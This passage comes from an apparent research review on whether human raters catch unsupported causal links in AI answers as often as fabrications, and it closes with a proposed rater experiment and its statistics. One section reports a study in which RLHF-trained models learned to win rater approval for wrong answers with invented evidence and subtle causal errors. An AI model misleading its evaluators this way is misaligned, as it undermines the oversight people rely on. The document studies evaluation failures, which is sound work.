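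Many raters score an answer after they finish reading it, and by then they may have forgotten which links it stated and which they filled in themselves. *Psychology of Pragmatic Implication* (Harris and Monaco, 1978) discusses research on claims that a sentence suggests but doesn't logically require. For example, someone who reads that a karate champion hit a cement block may later remember reading that he broke it.

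Advertisers can exploit people's habit of filling in missing links. *Comprehension of Pragmatic Implications in Advertising* (Harris, 1977) tested mock commercials that either asserted a claim or only implied it. One urged listeners to get through a whole winter without colds, and then to take Eradicold pills as directed, but never said that the pills prevent colds. The listener supplies that link, just as a reader supplies one between two neighbouring facts in an AI answer. People often treated the implied claims as asserted. Warning them made this less common but did not stop it.

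The research on economics texts found that inferences fade. Experts took about 350 milliseconds longer to confirm a premise they had inferred than one they had read when the researchers asked straight after the sentence, and about 1,300 milliseconds longer when they asked at the end of the text. Readers can still accept a link that they are slow to confirm, and the experts may have worked it out again from what they knew. A rater who did the same at the end of an answer would be relying on their own knowledge, not on the answer or its sources.

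### Irrelevant detail

Readers also judge explanations partly by how satisfying they are, which can have little to do with whether the explanation works. *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008) gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by a good or a bad explanation. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that they have trouble taking another person's point of view. The bad one was that they make more mistakes when judging other people's knowledge than their own, which only restates the finding as if it were the cause.

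Some versions also attributed the effect to brain circuits in the frontal lobe, "known to be involved in self-knowledge". This claim added nothing to the explanation, but 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students rated bad explanations higher when they included it. The 48 experts did not, and they rated good explanations lower when they included it.

A preregistered replication supports part of this. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, collected ratings online from 430 people with different levels of expertise. Adding neuroscience again raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. But it did not help bad explanations significantly more than good ones, so it seems to have made explanations more appealing in general rather than hiding the faults in bad ones.

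The average scores are more worrying for anyone who relies on raters. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations scored 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, so raters judged the bad explanations slightly favourably even though they explained nothing. Greater expertise did not significantly widen the gap between the two scores. The experts were less impressed by the neuroscience, but the study gives no clear evidence that they were better at recognising circular explanations.

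The effect also depends on the example. Väth and colleagues had used the item about knowing a fact in a classroom exercise with 887 students since 2008. In that exercise, the neuroscience lowered the rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 on a scale from −2 to 2 and hardly changed the rating of the bad one. Väth and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments that found a mild overall effect among laypeople. The effect was stronger when people rated their satisfaction or understanding than when they rated how convincing the material was. An evaluator who asks "How good is this explanation?" may therefore get a different answer from one who asks whether its reasons support its conclusion.

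Length may have a similar influence. *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2015) found that people judged longer explanations more satisfying, although length does not fully explain the appeal of neuroscience. According to *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, people also prefer explanations with more causal factors. An answer with several unsupported causes could therefore please a rater more than one with a single sound cause.

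### The prediction for raters

Together, these studies predict that raters will miss an unsupported link most often when it is plausible, when the topic is unfamiliar, and when nobody asks them about the link.

Here, a missing premise is "plausible" if nothing the rater knows rules it out. If the validation model is right, a rater will usually catch a link whose premise contradicts common knowledge. Raters can miss other links.

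| What the rater knows about the premise | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| It is false | Water makes fires hotter | The rater notices the bad link |
| Nothing either way | Propellants must combine with the product | The rater passes the link without testing it |
| The rater wrongly believes it | Smaller planets spin more slowly | The rater tests the link and passes it |
| It is true, but the sources don't establish it | Tambora's eruption cooled Europe | The rater passes a link that the sources don't support |

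The last row is an exception to the prediction about unfamiliar topics. Knowing the subject helps a rater judge whether a link is true, but it may make it harder to judge whether particular documents support that link. A climate scientist might not notice the gap between the two Tambora documents. None of the experiments tested this, because their readers were trying to understand a text, not compare it with its sources.

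Asking about the link should help, but the question has to be specific. Three-quarters of the people who looked for general improvements to the spray-can text missed the contradiction, even though they had a reason to read critically. We also can't assume that the effects of the three conditions add up, since no study here varied all of them together.

The prediction compares some links with others, so it doesn't imply that raters miss bad links more often than fabrications. A person who knows nothing about spray cans can't recognise an invented boiling point either. An invented figure is easier to look up than an unstated premise, but experiments that put both kinds of error in AI-written answers would have to test whether that makes bad links harder to catch in practice.

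## Whether raters miss bridging claims more than fabrications

Raters who check AI answers may miss a larger share of unsupported bridging claims than of fabrications. To test this hypothesis directly, a researcher would give the same raters both kinds of error, matched for how plausible they are and how much depends on them. One version of the outage report might claim without evidence that the crash took the website offline. Another might claim that the database crashed twice, when the log records one crash. The raters would also need to judge versions with neither error, so the researcher could count false alarms.

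A search found no experiment testing whether raters miss bridging claims more than fabrications, though one may exist. The closest studies either compare other pairs of errors or combine many kinds in a single score. Most show that people accept flawed AI answers, but few show which flaws people missed.

### Missing steps and invented details

In one experiment, people missed gaps in an AI's reasoning more often than they missed invented details. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people a picture, a short description of a situation, and an AI's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some people read sound reasoning. For others, the researchers had removed an important step, reversed a step so that it contradicted the rest, or added a detail found in neither the picture nor the description. Everyone then said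 whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

| Reasoning | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Step removed | 39.4% |
| Step reversed | 69.0% |
| Detail invented | 66.3% |

People missed about 61% of the removed steps and 34% of the invented details. The difference held whether or not the AI's verdict matched the answer in the dataset. When it matched, 31% of people noticed a removed step, 51% noticed an invented detail, and 4% objected to sound reasoning. When it didn't match, 48% noticed a removed step, 78% noticed an invented detail, and 27% objected to sound reasoning. The rise in all three suggests that people sometimes report an error in the reasoning because they disagree with the conclusion.

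A removed step resembles an unsupported link because both leave a conclusion without a premise it needs. But here the missing premise was true. Suppose that, in the description, a man rides off on his neighbour's bicycle without asking. Sound reasoning would include the fact that the bicycle wasn't his before the conclusion that he did wrong. If the researchers removed that step, a participant could correctly supply it from the description. With an unsupported link, the description wouldn't show who owned the bicycle. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have considered the missing steps too obvious to mention.

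The invented details were also unusually easy to check because participants could look at the picture, whereas a reader of an ordinary AI answer can't see at a glance that a date is made up. Both features of the experiment probably widened the gap, so comparing links and facts in a written report might produce a smaller gap or none.

The items weren't matched either. Each person judged only one explanation, and each situation appeared with only one kind of error. The paper's error categories also don't separate links from facts. Its definition of a hallucination includes invented causal links, and its definition of a contradiction includes a conclusion that the earlier steps don't support. Its editing rules mainly produced invented visual details and reversed steps, so the experiment probably contained few added links of either kind.

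People who missed an error trusted the AI about as much as people who read sound reasoning. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often someone missed a removed step and still relied heavily on the AI. The figure is 27.5% of cases in the main text, but an appendix gives 42% when the verdict was correct and 35% when it was not. In both versions, the rate was much higher for removed steps than for the other two errors.

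Part of the gap may depend on what a checker is looking for. When Park and colleagues asked an AI judge only whether the reasoning contained an error, it caught 31% of removed steps and 82% of invented details. When they gave it definitions of the three errors, it caught 79% and 99%, and the false-alarm rate stayed at 20%. Telling it to look for missing premises raised the share of removed steps it caught to 90%, but it also flagged half of the sound explanations. They did not test these instructions on people.

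### Nine kinds of error in maths solutions

A study of school maths comes closer to giving the same raters both kinds of error. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 university students check ten worked solutions each. One solution was correct, and the other nine each contained a different kind of planted error, including a missing step, a hallucination, a wrong calculation and a confused formula. The students decided whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

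The study was mainly meant to compare ways of displaying the solutions. Students who read plain text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly. Students did better with three interactive formats, judging 80.6% correctly with highlighted text shown one step at a time, 82.5% with a version resembling computer code, and 85.6% with a diagram connecting the quantities.

However, a student who marked all ten solutions as incorrect without reading them would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any format. The LoReFact dataset has the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and explain that including nine correct solutions to balance the nine faulty ones would have made the session too long. How often students found the faulty step is a better measure, because marking everything as incorrect doesn't reveal where the error is. Students found it 66.1% of the time with plain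 text and 85.2% with the diagram.

The paper also mistakenly reports the same test result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for whether students judged the solutions correctly, whether they found the faulty step, and how long they took. Three different measures would almost never give the same result to two decimal places, so at least two of these are probably copying errors. The comparisons between pairs of formats have different values, and they support the benefit for accuracy but not for speed.

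The paper doesn't test whether students overlooked missing steps more often than hallucinations, which is the important comparison here. It charts accuracy for each kind of error, but tests only whether the display formats differed within each kind, and finds no significant differences. Since every student judged one error of each kind, anyone with the individual answers could compare the number of students who caught the hallucination but not the missing step with the number who did the reverse.

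Even that result might not apply to ordinary explanations. A missing step in a maths problem often makes the final number wrong, so a student can discover it by doing the calculation. The student can also easily check for an invented quantity, because the whole problem is on the screen. A reader of the outage report can't make either check.

### Subtle fabrications

Some fabrications are much easier to notice than others, so a study's choice of fabrications can make bridging claims look harder or easier to catch by comparison. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) asked 419 people to rate the accuracy of 18 answers from 1 to 5. Six answers were genuine, six contained a minor fabrication and six a major one. For one question, the correct answer was "white", which the minor version changed to a pale violet and the major version to neon green, supposedly a secret guarded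 by space agencies.

Genuine answers had an average rating of 3.99, minor fabrications 3.21 and major ones 2.43. If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as catching the error, people caught 29% of the minor fabrications and 53% of the major ones. Someone choosing ratings at random would have caught 40%. A general warning that answers might be inaccurate raised the share caught from 25% to 32% for minor fabrications and from 48% to 57% for major ones, without significantly changing the ratings of genuine answers.

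The study compared fabrications that differed in how subtle they were, so it can't show whether bad links are harder to catch than fabrications. It does show that people can miss most fabrications if the errors are subtle enough. People would miss more bad links than fabrications in an experiment that compared a plausible "because" with a neon-green fabrication, but they might miss fewer if it compared an absurd "because" with the pale violet one.

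Raters' explanations of their judgments may not answer this question either. When Nahar and colleagues asked participants why they had judged answers to be false, 58% mentioned logical errors, though the researchers had meant to plant fabrications. Some of the fabrications may have created contradictions, so a rater who reports a logical error hasn't necessarily found an unsupported bridging claim.

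Experienced evaluators also missed errors of both kinds in a small study by Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), *Plausibility as Failure*. Three members of the research team judged four chatbots' answers to 23 questions, and two others analysed the judgements. When DeepSeek planned a journey to a meeting, it allowed spare time to reach the station but none to reach the meeting, yet it still received mostly favourable ratings. The evaluators also tended to reward long answers with many references, including one in which ChatGPT cited pages that did not exist.

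One case is hard to classify. When asked how a UNESCO charter on AI education had changed, Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, but then listed changes UNESCO had made in the field. None of the evaluators objected. Oliveira and colleagues treat the list as speculation, because a charter that doesn't exist can't have changed. An evaluator could also call it an unsupported link between real documents and an imaginary one. The study can suggest what raters overlook, but it gives no rates for different kinds of error, so it can't show which kind they overlook most.

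### Answers trained to win approval

Raters may miss more errors if a model has learned what raters like. Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's judgements of answers, train a second model to predict those judgements, and adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted scores. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing.

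The researchers hired 35 people to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each answer. In each answer, the model chose one of two options and argued for it. Another ten people, all students with programming experience, judged a set of programs, with ten minutes for each. For the programs, the researchers used two easy tests in place of predicted human approval.

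The training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but people approved a larger share of their wrong answers. On the reading questions, this share rose from 41.0% to 65.1% when the scoring model had learned from judgements of similar arguments, and from 46.7% to 70.2% when it had learned from general chatbot preferences. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

Wen and colleagues also read the arguments to find out why. After training, the model's invented evidence was more convincing, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. It still made causal errors, but these were subtle, whereas evaluators had often recognised the ones it made before training. The paper doesn't count how many people each kind of flaw misled, so it's unclear how much of the rise of about 24 points came from fabrications and how much from causal errors.

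One example from Wen and colleagues contains both a fabrication and an unsupported bridging claim. The question was about the effect of redirecting funds towards open-access journals, which are free to read, and the model wrongly answered that publishers would have more money. Before training, it argued that publishers could spend the money they would have made from subscriptions, which is the money they would no longer receive. After training, it quoted estimates that open access would add billions of dollars to national economies. Wen and colleagues describe these figures as fabricated. An evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." Even if the figures were real, gains to national economies wouldn't show that publishers would have more money. The evaluator accepted both the fabrication and the unsupported link, and a single verdict on the answer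 can't show which was more persuasive.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs in the code may explain much of the original paper's result. In the reading task, the scoring model was not given the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model in training was given only the opening of each passage, which in nearly nine in ten cases did not contain enough information to answer the question, so it had little chance of learning to be correct but could still learn to be persuasive.

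Chandna and colleagues corrected these problems in one of the reading experiments and also used a newer model and different prompts. Accuracy then rose to about 70%, and they found no sign that the model was learning to win approval for wrong answers. The original team defended the missing passage as realistic, because a rater with little time can't read a long article either.

The correction casts doubt on whether ordinary training produces such misleading answers, but it included no new human ratings, so it doesn't change the original study's finding that people approved more of the wrong answers. It also makes those answers less useful as evidence about bridging claims, because a model that can't see most of the passage will probably invent more evidence than usual. Fabrications may therefore account for an unusually large share of what misled people.

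### When reading the reasons helps

One experiment found that showing people the reasoning behind a wrong answer can considerably help them reject it, which would be unlikely if people generally overlooked bad links. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten logic questions each from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Everyone saw an AI's answer to each question, and four of the ten answers were wrong. Some people also saw the AI's explanation, an expert's explanation, or the probability that the AI assigned to each option.

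| What people saw | Recovered from a wrong AI answer | Agreed with a correct AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI answer only | 27.5% | 62.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 35.0% | 55.0% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 36.2% | 68.3% |
| Answer and AI explanation | 47.5% | 89.2% |

"Recovered" means the person rejected the AI's answer and chose the correct one. People who read the AI's explanations did this more often, and they also agreed more with its correct answers, so the explanations didn't just make them suspicious of everything.

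This is probably evidence that people can notice bad links. The facts in an LSAT question are printed on the page, so an argument for a wrong option usually has to contain a reasoning error. A reader can compare that argument with the question line by line. But Cohen and colleagues didn't record what was wrong with each explanation. Some people may have recovered without noticing the bad link, because the explanation also contained a useful analysis of the question. Even in the best group, people failed to recover from more than half of the AI's mistakes.

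The study was also small. Each recovery rate comes from 20 people judging four wrong answers each, so the improvement is from 22 to 38 answers out of 80. If all the answers were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time, but answers from the same person are not independent. The paper also reports the same statistic, H(3) = 22.30, for both recovery and overall accuracy, and one of these is probably a copying error.

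The benefit did not extend to visual puzzles, in which people had to work out the missing part of a pattern. On these puzzles, people who read AI explanations had the lowest recovery rate of the four groups with AI help (16.2%), though the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant. In another experiment with such puzzles, seeing an explanation after the AI's answer made people more confident but no more accurate. Perhaps people find it easier to compare an argument with a written question than with a pattern of shapes.

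### Noticing an error and verifying it

A rater may miss an error because nothing seems wrong, or may suspect an error but be unable to confirm it. The chance of catching one is

P(catch) = P(notice) × P(confirm, once noticed).

Suppose raters notice half of the fabrications and half of the unsupported bridging claims, but can confirm 90% of the fabrications they notice and only 40% of the bridging claims. They will catch 45% of the fabrications and 20% of the bridging claims, although the bridging claims are no harder to notice. They would get almost the same result if they could confirm 90% of the errors they noticed of either kind, but noticed only 22% of the bridging claims. Highlighting every "because" might help raters notice more bridging claims in the second case, but in the first case they would need better evidence or more time.

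Bridging claims may well be harder to check than fabrications. Someone who doubts that a UNESCO charter exists can search UNESCO's website, but no website lists the causes of a company's outages. None of the studies here measured how often raters can confirm that a bridging claim is unsupported, or how long it takes.

A later experiment on fabrications suggests that good evidence helps but is often not enough. In *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 560 people each rated nine answers. One group saw three Google results beside each answer, another ran its own searches, and a third had no search results. The table gives the average accuracy ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

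| Group | Genuine | Minor fabrication | Major fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

About 91% of the search results people saw contained a correct answer. Seeing the results lowered people's ratings of both major and minor fabrications, but they still rated the minor ones as more accurate than not. People in every group were also less confident in their ratings of minor fabrications than of major ones or genuine answers. Some may have sensed a problem they couldn't confirm. An unsupported link between two facts could leave raters in that position more often, since a search can easily return pages that mention both facts but not the connection.

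The studies also differ in the evidence they gave people, which affects how much of each result reflects noticing and how much reflects verifying.

| Study | Evidence available to raters | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | The picture and description | People report a removed step less often than an invented detail they can check on the spot. |
| Zhou and colleagues | The whole maths problem | The display format affects how well students find errors. |
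| Nahar and colleagues (2024) | None supplied | People miss subtle fabrications more often than blatant ones. |
| Nahar and colleagues (2025) | Search results, for two of the three groups | Search results help people doubt fabrications, but many still pass. |
| Oliveira and colleagues | The chatbots' references | Experienced evaluators can miss both faulty reasoning and bad sources. |
| Wen and colleagues | A long passage and three minutes, or a program to test in ten | A model can learn to write wrong answers that people approve more often, at least under flawed training. |
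| Cohen and colleagues | The whole question or puzzle | Reading an AI's reasons can help people reject its wrong answers to written logic questions. |

Only the first of these results favours the hypothesis, and it concerns noticing. People probably notice a gap in reasoning less readily than an invented detail in plain view. In ordinary AI answers, where the rater sees neither the missing premise nor the true fact, it is still unknown whether unsupported links are harder to notice, harder to verify, or both.

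## Designing a test of what raters miss

An evaluator could use 60 accurate answers, 120 raters and two sets of instructions to run the missing comparison between unsupported links and fabrications. Paying the raters would cost about $1,000 if the answers were short.

### Three versions of each answer

The test designer starts with accurate answers and their sources. In each answer, the designer chooses a passage that contains facts and a link stated in the sources, then writes two altered versions of it. In an extended version of the outage example, the server log also records that a full disk caused the database crash. As before, neither the log nor the status page includes a cause for the outage.

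| Version | Passage |
|---|---|
| Untouched | The full disk crashed the database at 09:18. The website went offline at 09:20, but the cause is unclear. |
| Unsupported link | The full disk crashed the database at 09:18. The website went offline at 09:20 because of the crash. |
| Fabrication | The full disk crashed the database twice by 09:18. The website went offline at 09:20, but the cause is unclear. |

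Without the words "but the cause is unclear", readers would infer that the crash took the website offline, so even the untouched version would imply the unsupported link. The rest of the report is identical in all three versions, including its advice to start the investigation with the database. That advice has to be reasonable without either error, or raters could rightly object to the untouched version.

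The two errors should differ in kind but otherwise be about equally hard to catch. A pilot with people who won't take part in the main study can test this.

| Property | How to match it |
|---|---|
| Plausibility | Pilot readers rate how likely each altered passage is to be true, without seeing the sources. |
| Importance to the conclusion | They rate how much each error strengthens the report's advice. |
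| Position | Both errors go in the same passage. |
| Length | The versions differ by only a few words. |
| Effort to check | Other pilot readers get the altered passage and the sources, and the evaluator times how long they take to reach the right verdict. |

The effort of checking is the hardest to match. A rater can refute an invented time with one line of the log, but has to read both sources to find that neither mentions a link. An invented second crash is a better match because the rater has to read the whole log to rule it out.

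Matching links and fabrications on effort shows whether links are harder to notice when everything else is equal, but it also removes from the test any real difference in how long the two take to check. An evaluator who wants to know what raters miss in practice should add some pairs not matched on effort and report them separately.

### Who sees which version

No rater should see the same answer twice, because comparing two versions would give the error away. Divide the 60 answers into five blocks of 12 and rotate the versions within each block:

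| | Answers 1–4 | Answers 5–8 | Answers 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List A | Untouched | Link | Fabrication |
| List B | Link | Fabrication | Untouched |
| List C | Fabrication | Untouched | Link |

Five blocks make 15 lists. Assigning four raters to each list takes 60 raters, and four of them will judge each version of every answer. Each list also needs four extra untouched answers, for a total of 16, half of them sound. Without these, two-thirds of the answers would contain an error, and raters would learn to expect one.

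A second group of 60 raters gets the same lists with a different instruction. One group answers the question "Is this answer accurate, according to the sources?" The other answers "Do the sources support each fact in this answer, and each connection it makes between facts?" Each rater gets only one question, because a rater who had seen the one about connections would keep it in mind while answering the other. The question about connections also mentions facts so that raters keep looking for fabrications.

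For each answer, raters record how sure they are that it contains an error, on a scale from 1 to 6, then mark any problem and write a line explaining it. An overall verdict isn't enough. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected judgements of chatbot answers to medical questions. Among answers of one or two sections in which every section contained an error, the most common overall rating was "fully accurate".

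The explanation is necessary because people mark the same error in different ways. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a summary that mentions a "record number of sales" when the source mentions no record. An annotator could reasonably highlight "record", "record number" or the whole phrase.

Even people who write annotation guidelines disagree about what to mark as an error. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), seven of the authors marked errors in the same 12 texts. Their average agreement was an F1 of 0.444, where 1 means identical marks. To qualify for the study, crowdworkers had to score above 0.5 against the authors' marks on five of the texts, which is higher than the authors' own average. Of 230 people, 50 passed. The authors later reviewed 108 of the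 crowdworkers' marks and considered only 45% of them correct.

The scoring rule can affect a score as much as the rater does. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, examined 376 cases in which one person's marks fell inside the wider area that others had marked. The average score was 0.03 under a rule that required exact boundaries, 0.61 under one that measured shared characters, and 1.00 under one that accepted any mark inside the area.

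The simplest scoring rule for this study is to count a hit when the rater marks any part of the altered passage and identifies the planted error in their explanation. The people who judge these explanations shouldn't know which instruction the rater received.

### Why detection rates mislead

A rater who objects to every "because" will catch every bad causal link, so the study also has to count false alarms, which are objections to the same passage in the unaltered explanation. An objection to the sound link in that passage counts as a false alarm for links, and an objection to a true fact counts as a false alarm for fabrications.

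Signal detection theory combines the two rates in a sensitivity index called d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(25%) is −0.67 and z(10%) is −1.28. If d′ is 0, the rater can't tell faulty passages from sound ones, and higher values mean better discrimination. A second measure, c, describes the rater's bias:

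c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

A positive c means that the rater is reluctant to report errors, and a negative one means that the rater reports them too readily.

| Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 65% | 18.5% | 1.28 | 0.26 |

The first two rows have the same detection rate, but raters in the second are much worse at telling good links from bad ones. Raters in the third row catch more errors than those in the first only because they object more often. If the question about connections moved raters from the first row to the third, someone who saw only the detection rates would conclude that the question had worked.

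Instructions often make people more or less willing to flag a problem without making them better at recognising one. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, cite research showing that the definition of reasonable doubt given to jurors changed their willingness to convict, but not their ability to distinguish guilty defendants from innocent ones. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that two games meant to teach people to recognise fake news led players to call more stories false, including true ones, without improving their ability to tell the two apart. Language models can react in the same way. When Peisakhovsky and colleagues told GPT-4o that a summary contained errors, it found 55% of them instead of 51%, but the share of its objections that were correct fell from 77% to 70%.

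According to Stanislaw and Todorov, d′ is independent of bias only if the rater's sense that something is wrong is normally distributed for both faulty and sound items, with the same spread for each. The evaluator can test these assumptions with confidence ratings, but not with yes-or-no answers. A six-point scale gives five pairs of hit and false-alarm rates, one for each possible cut-off, which the evaluator can also use to calculate the area under the curve (the AUC used for MontageLie).

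With only a few answers per rater, some raters will have no false alarms, which makes d′ infinite. A common correction is to add 0.5 to each rater's count of hits and count of false alarms, and 1 to the number of chances for each.

### How many raters

Suppose raters catch 65% of fabrications and 50% of unsupported links. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, the number of judgements needed in each condition is

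n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ is 0.65, p₂ is 0.50 and p is their average, 0.575. This gives (1.370 + 0.580)² ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 169.1, or 170 judgements per condition.

The formula assumes that the judgements are independent, but several judgements by one strict rater tend to be alike. *Randomized community trial on nosocomial infection control educational module for nurses*, the protocol for a trial in Yemen, uses this formula and then allows for nurses in the same hospital being alike. It multiplies the sample by

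1 + (m − 1) × ICC.

There, m is the number of nurses per hospital, while here it is the number of judgements per rater in one condition. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how alike one rater's judgements are, usually from 0 to 1. Each rater in this design judges four unsupported links. If the ICC is 0.1, which is a guess until a pilot measures it, the multiplier is 1.3 and the study needs 221 judgements, so sixty raters are enough because they provide 240.

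That is still a minimum, because answers vary as well as raters. If a study used only six links and two were obvious, those two could determine the result. Using 60 answers helps, and so does a statistical model that includes both raters and answers as sources of variation. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that the ideal number of raters for one dataset rose from 40 to 100 when the analysis took account of each rater's behaviour across items.

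These numbers are enough to compare links with fabrications under one instruction, or to compare the two instructions for links. Testing whether the question about connections narrows the gap between links and fabrications involves four detection rates, so detecting a 15-point change in that gap would take about twice as many judgements per condition.

Kasner and colleagues paid crowdworkers about $0.50 for each text of about 120 words, and the crowdworkers took 129 seconds per text. At those rates, 16 answers would take a rater 34 minutes, and all 1,920 judgements would cost about $960. Longer answers and sources would cost more.

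### Errors missing from the answer key

Answers the evaluator treats as sound may contain errors nobody planted. Peisakhovsky and colleagues took 500 summaries that an earlier dataset had labelled as consistent with their sources. They had a language model suggest possible errors, checked its suggestions by hand, and found at least one error in 128 of the summaries. Across the whole dataset, the number of known errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131.

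If the answer key is incomplete, raters are marked wrong for objecting to errors it omits. Suppose raters object to 50% of faulty answers and 10% of sound ones, and the evaluator scores whole answers. If 26% of the answers keyed as sound contain an error, as in those summaries, raters will object to about 20% of them. Their d′ will appear to be 0.83 instead of 1.28. Scoring only the chosen passage reduces this problem, because an unplanted error elsewhere in the answer no longer counts.

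The answer key can also change how accurate a checker appears. Cecil and Freedman found that individual annotators caught only 20% to 21% of the errors listed in a key that included decisions by adjudicators who later reviewed disputed sections. When only sections where all the annotators agreed were used, 2% of GPT-5's objections counted as correct. With the adjudicators' decisions included, 90% did. The second figure is probably much closer to the truth, but it may be too high because the adjudicators read GPT-5's comments before deciding. They also disagreed with each other in about a fifth to a third of the cases that two of them reviewed.

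Before the study, two people should therefore independently check every untouched answer and write down the missing premise behind each link. They should drop answers they can't settle, as Peisakhovsky and colleagues did with 181 examples. After the study, someone who doesn't know which instruction each rater received should review any unexpected objection that more than one rater made.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

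The two checkers' results can also give an estimate of how many errors remain. Suppose one finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second checker found 20 of the first one's 40, or half. If that checker finds half of all errors, the 30 must be half of the total:

estimated total = (40 × 30) ÷ 20 = 60.

Together they found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different errors, so about 10 remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many in a second catch are marked.

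The method assumes that an error one checker misses is no harder for the other to find. Plausible links are likely to break that assumption. If the answers contained another 40 unsupported links so plausible that neither checker questioned them, the two lists and the estimate of 60 would not change, although the true total would be 100. High agreement between checkers, such as the 92% reported for LoReFact, doesn't rule this out, because two people also agree when they both miss an error.

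Using a language model as the second checker may not solve the problem. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that models often missed additions to a summary that were true but absent from the source. When annotators replaced these additions with false ones, the models caught 88.1% of the false ones. A checker who knows that Tambora cooled Europe could miss the same unsupported link as the model for the same reason.

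The estimate can also be too high. If the checkers describe four of their shared errors so differently that nobody matches them, the overlap falls from 20 to 16 and the estimate rises to 75. The method is worth trying first on the planted errors, with checkers who don't know where those errors are. If it estimates 45 planted links when there are 60, the evaluator knows that it underestimates. Links and fabrications need separate estimates, since checkers may share more blind spots for one than for the other.

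### How the study can go wrong

Careless rating is a common problem. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of the crowdworkers who marked errors passed the attention checks, and many marked too much. The researchers suspected that people who couldn't quickly find a statement in a long source marked it as an error. Careless rating, like most other problems, leaves signs in the data.

| Problem | How it shows |
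|---|---|
| Raters aren't reading | They miss blatant errors included as attention checks, or finish implausibly fast. |
| Raters mark whatever they can't find | False alarms increase with the length of the sources. |
| Raters work out what the study is about | Hits and false alarms both rise during the session. |
| The altered wording sounds odd | People who never see the sources can pick out the altered versions. |
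| The pairs are badly matched | A few pairs account for most of the gap between links and fabrications. |
| The answer key is incomplete | Several raters make the same objection to an untouched answer. |
| Raters notice a bad link but can't confirm it | Their confidence is in the middle of the scale, and they remain unsure when someone points out the passage. |

A study that avoids all of these problems can still mislead if its planted errors differ from those models make. Belikova and Rykov warn that results on planted errors may not apply to natural ones. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) found that software could easily detect errors made by swapping answers between questions, but not the more plausible errors in the HaluEval dataset. The paper calls the HaluEval errors "real", but Belikova and Rykov class them as planted too, so the comparison mainly shows that crude planted errors are a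 poor substitute for subtle ones. *OptArgus* (2026) also points out that natural answers can contain several errors that affect one another, whereas this design plants one at a time.

There is some evidence on the other side. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained a detector on errors planted in reviews of scientific papers, then tested it on 1,161 real reviews. The detector caught all 20 genuine errors that annotators had identified, but its false-alarm rate was 22.1%, or about 250 false alarms if the rate is per review. Because the detector is software, the result may not apply to people.

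The evaluator can test whether planted links are easier to catch than natural ones by including some unsupported links that models wrote without being asked to. Two checkers would first have to confirm that the sources don't support these natural links. If raters catch 50% of the planted links but only 30% of the natural ones, with similar false alarms, the planted links were too easy to catch and the study has underestimated what raters miss.

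## Getting models to support, mark or drop their links

A developer who finds unsupported links in a model's answers can have the model find evidence for each link, mark it as an inference, or leave it out. The table shows each option applied to one sentence about the outage, "The website went offline because the database crashed."

| Treatment | Rewritten text |
|---|---|
| Link supported | According to the engineer's report, the website went offline because the database crashed. |
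| Link marked as inference | The website went offline two minutes after the database crashed. The crash may have caused the outage, but this is an inference from the times. |
| Link removed | The database crashed at 09:18, and the website went offline at 09:20. The sources don't give a cause for the outage. |

The first version is possible only if an engineer's report names the crash as the cause. The third needs its last sentence to stop readers from inferring the cause anyway.

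### Choosing the evidence first

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, have a model choose its evidence before it writes:

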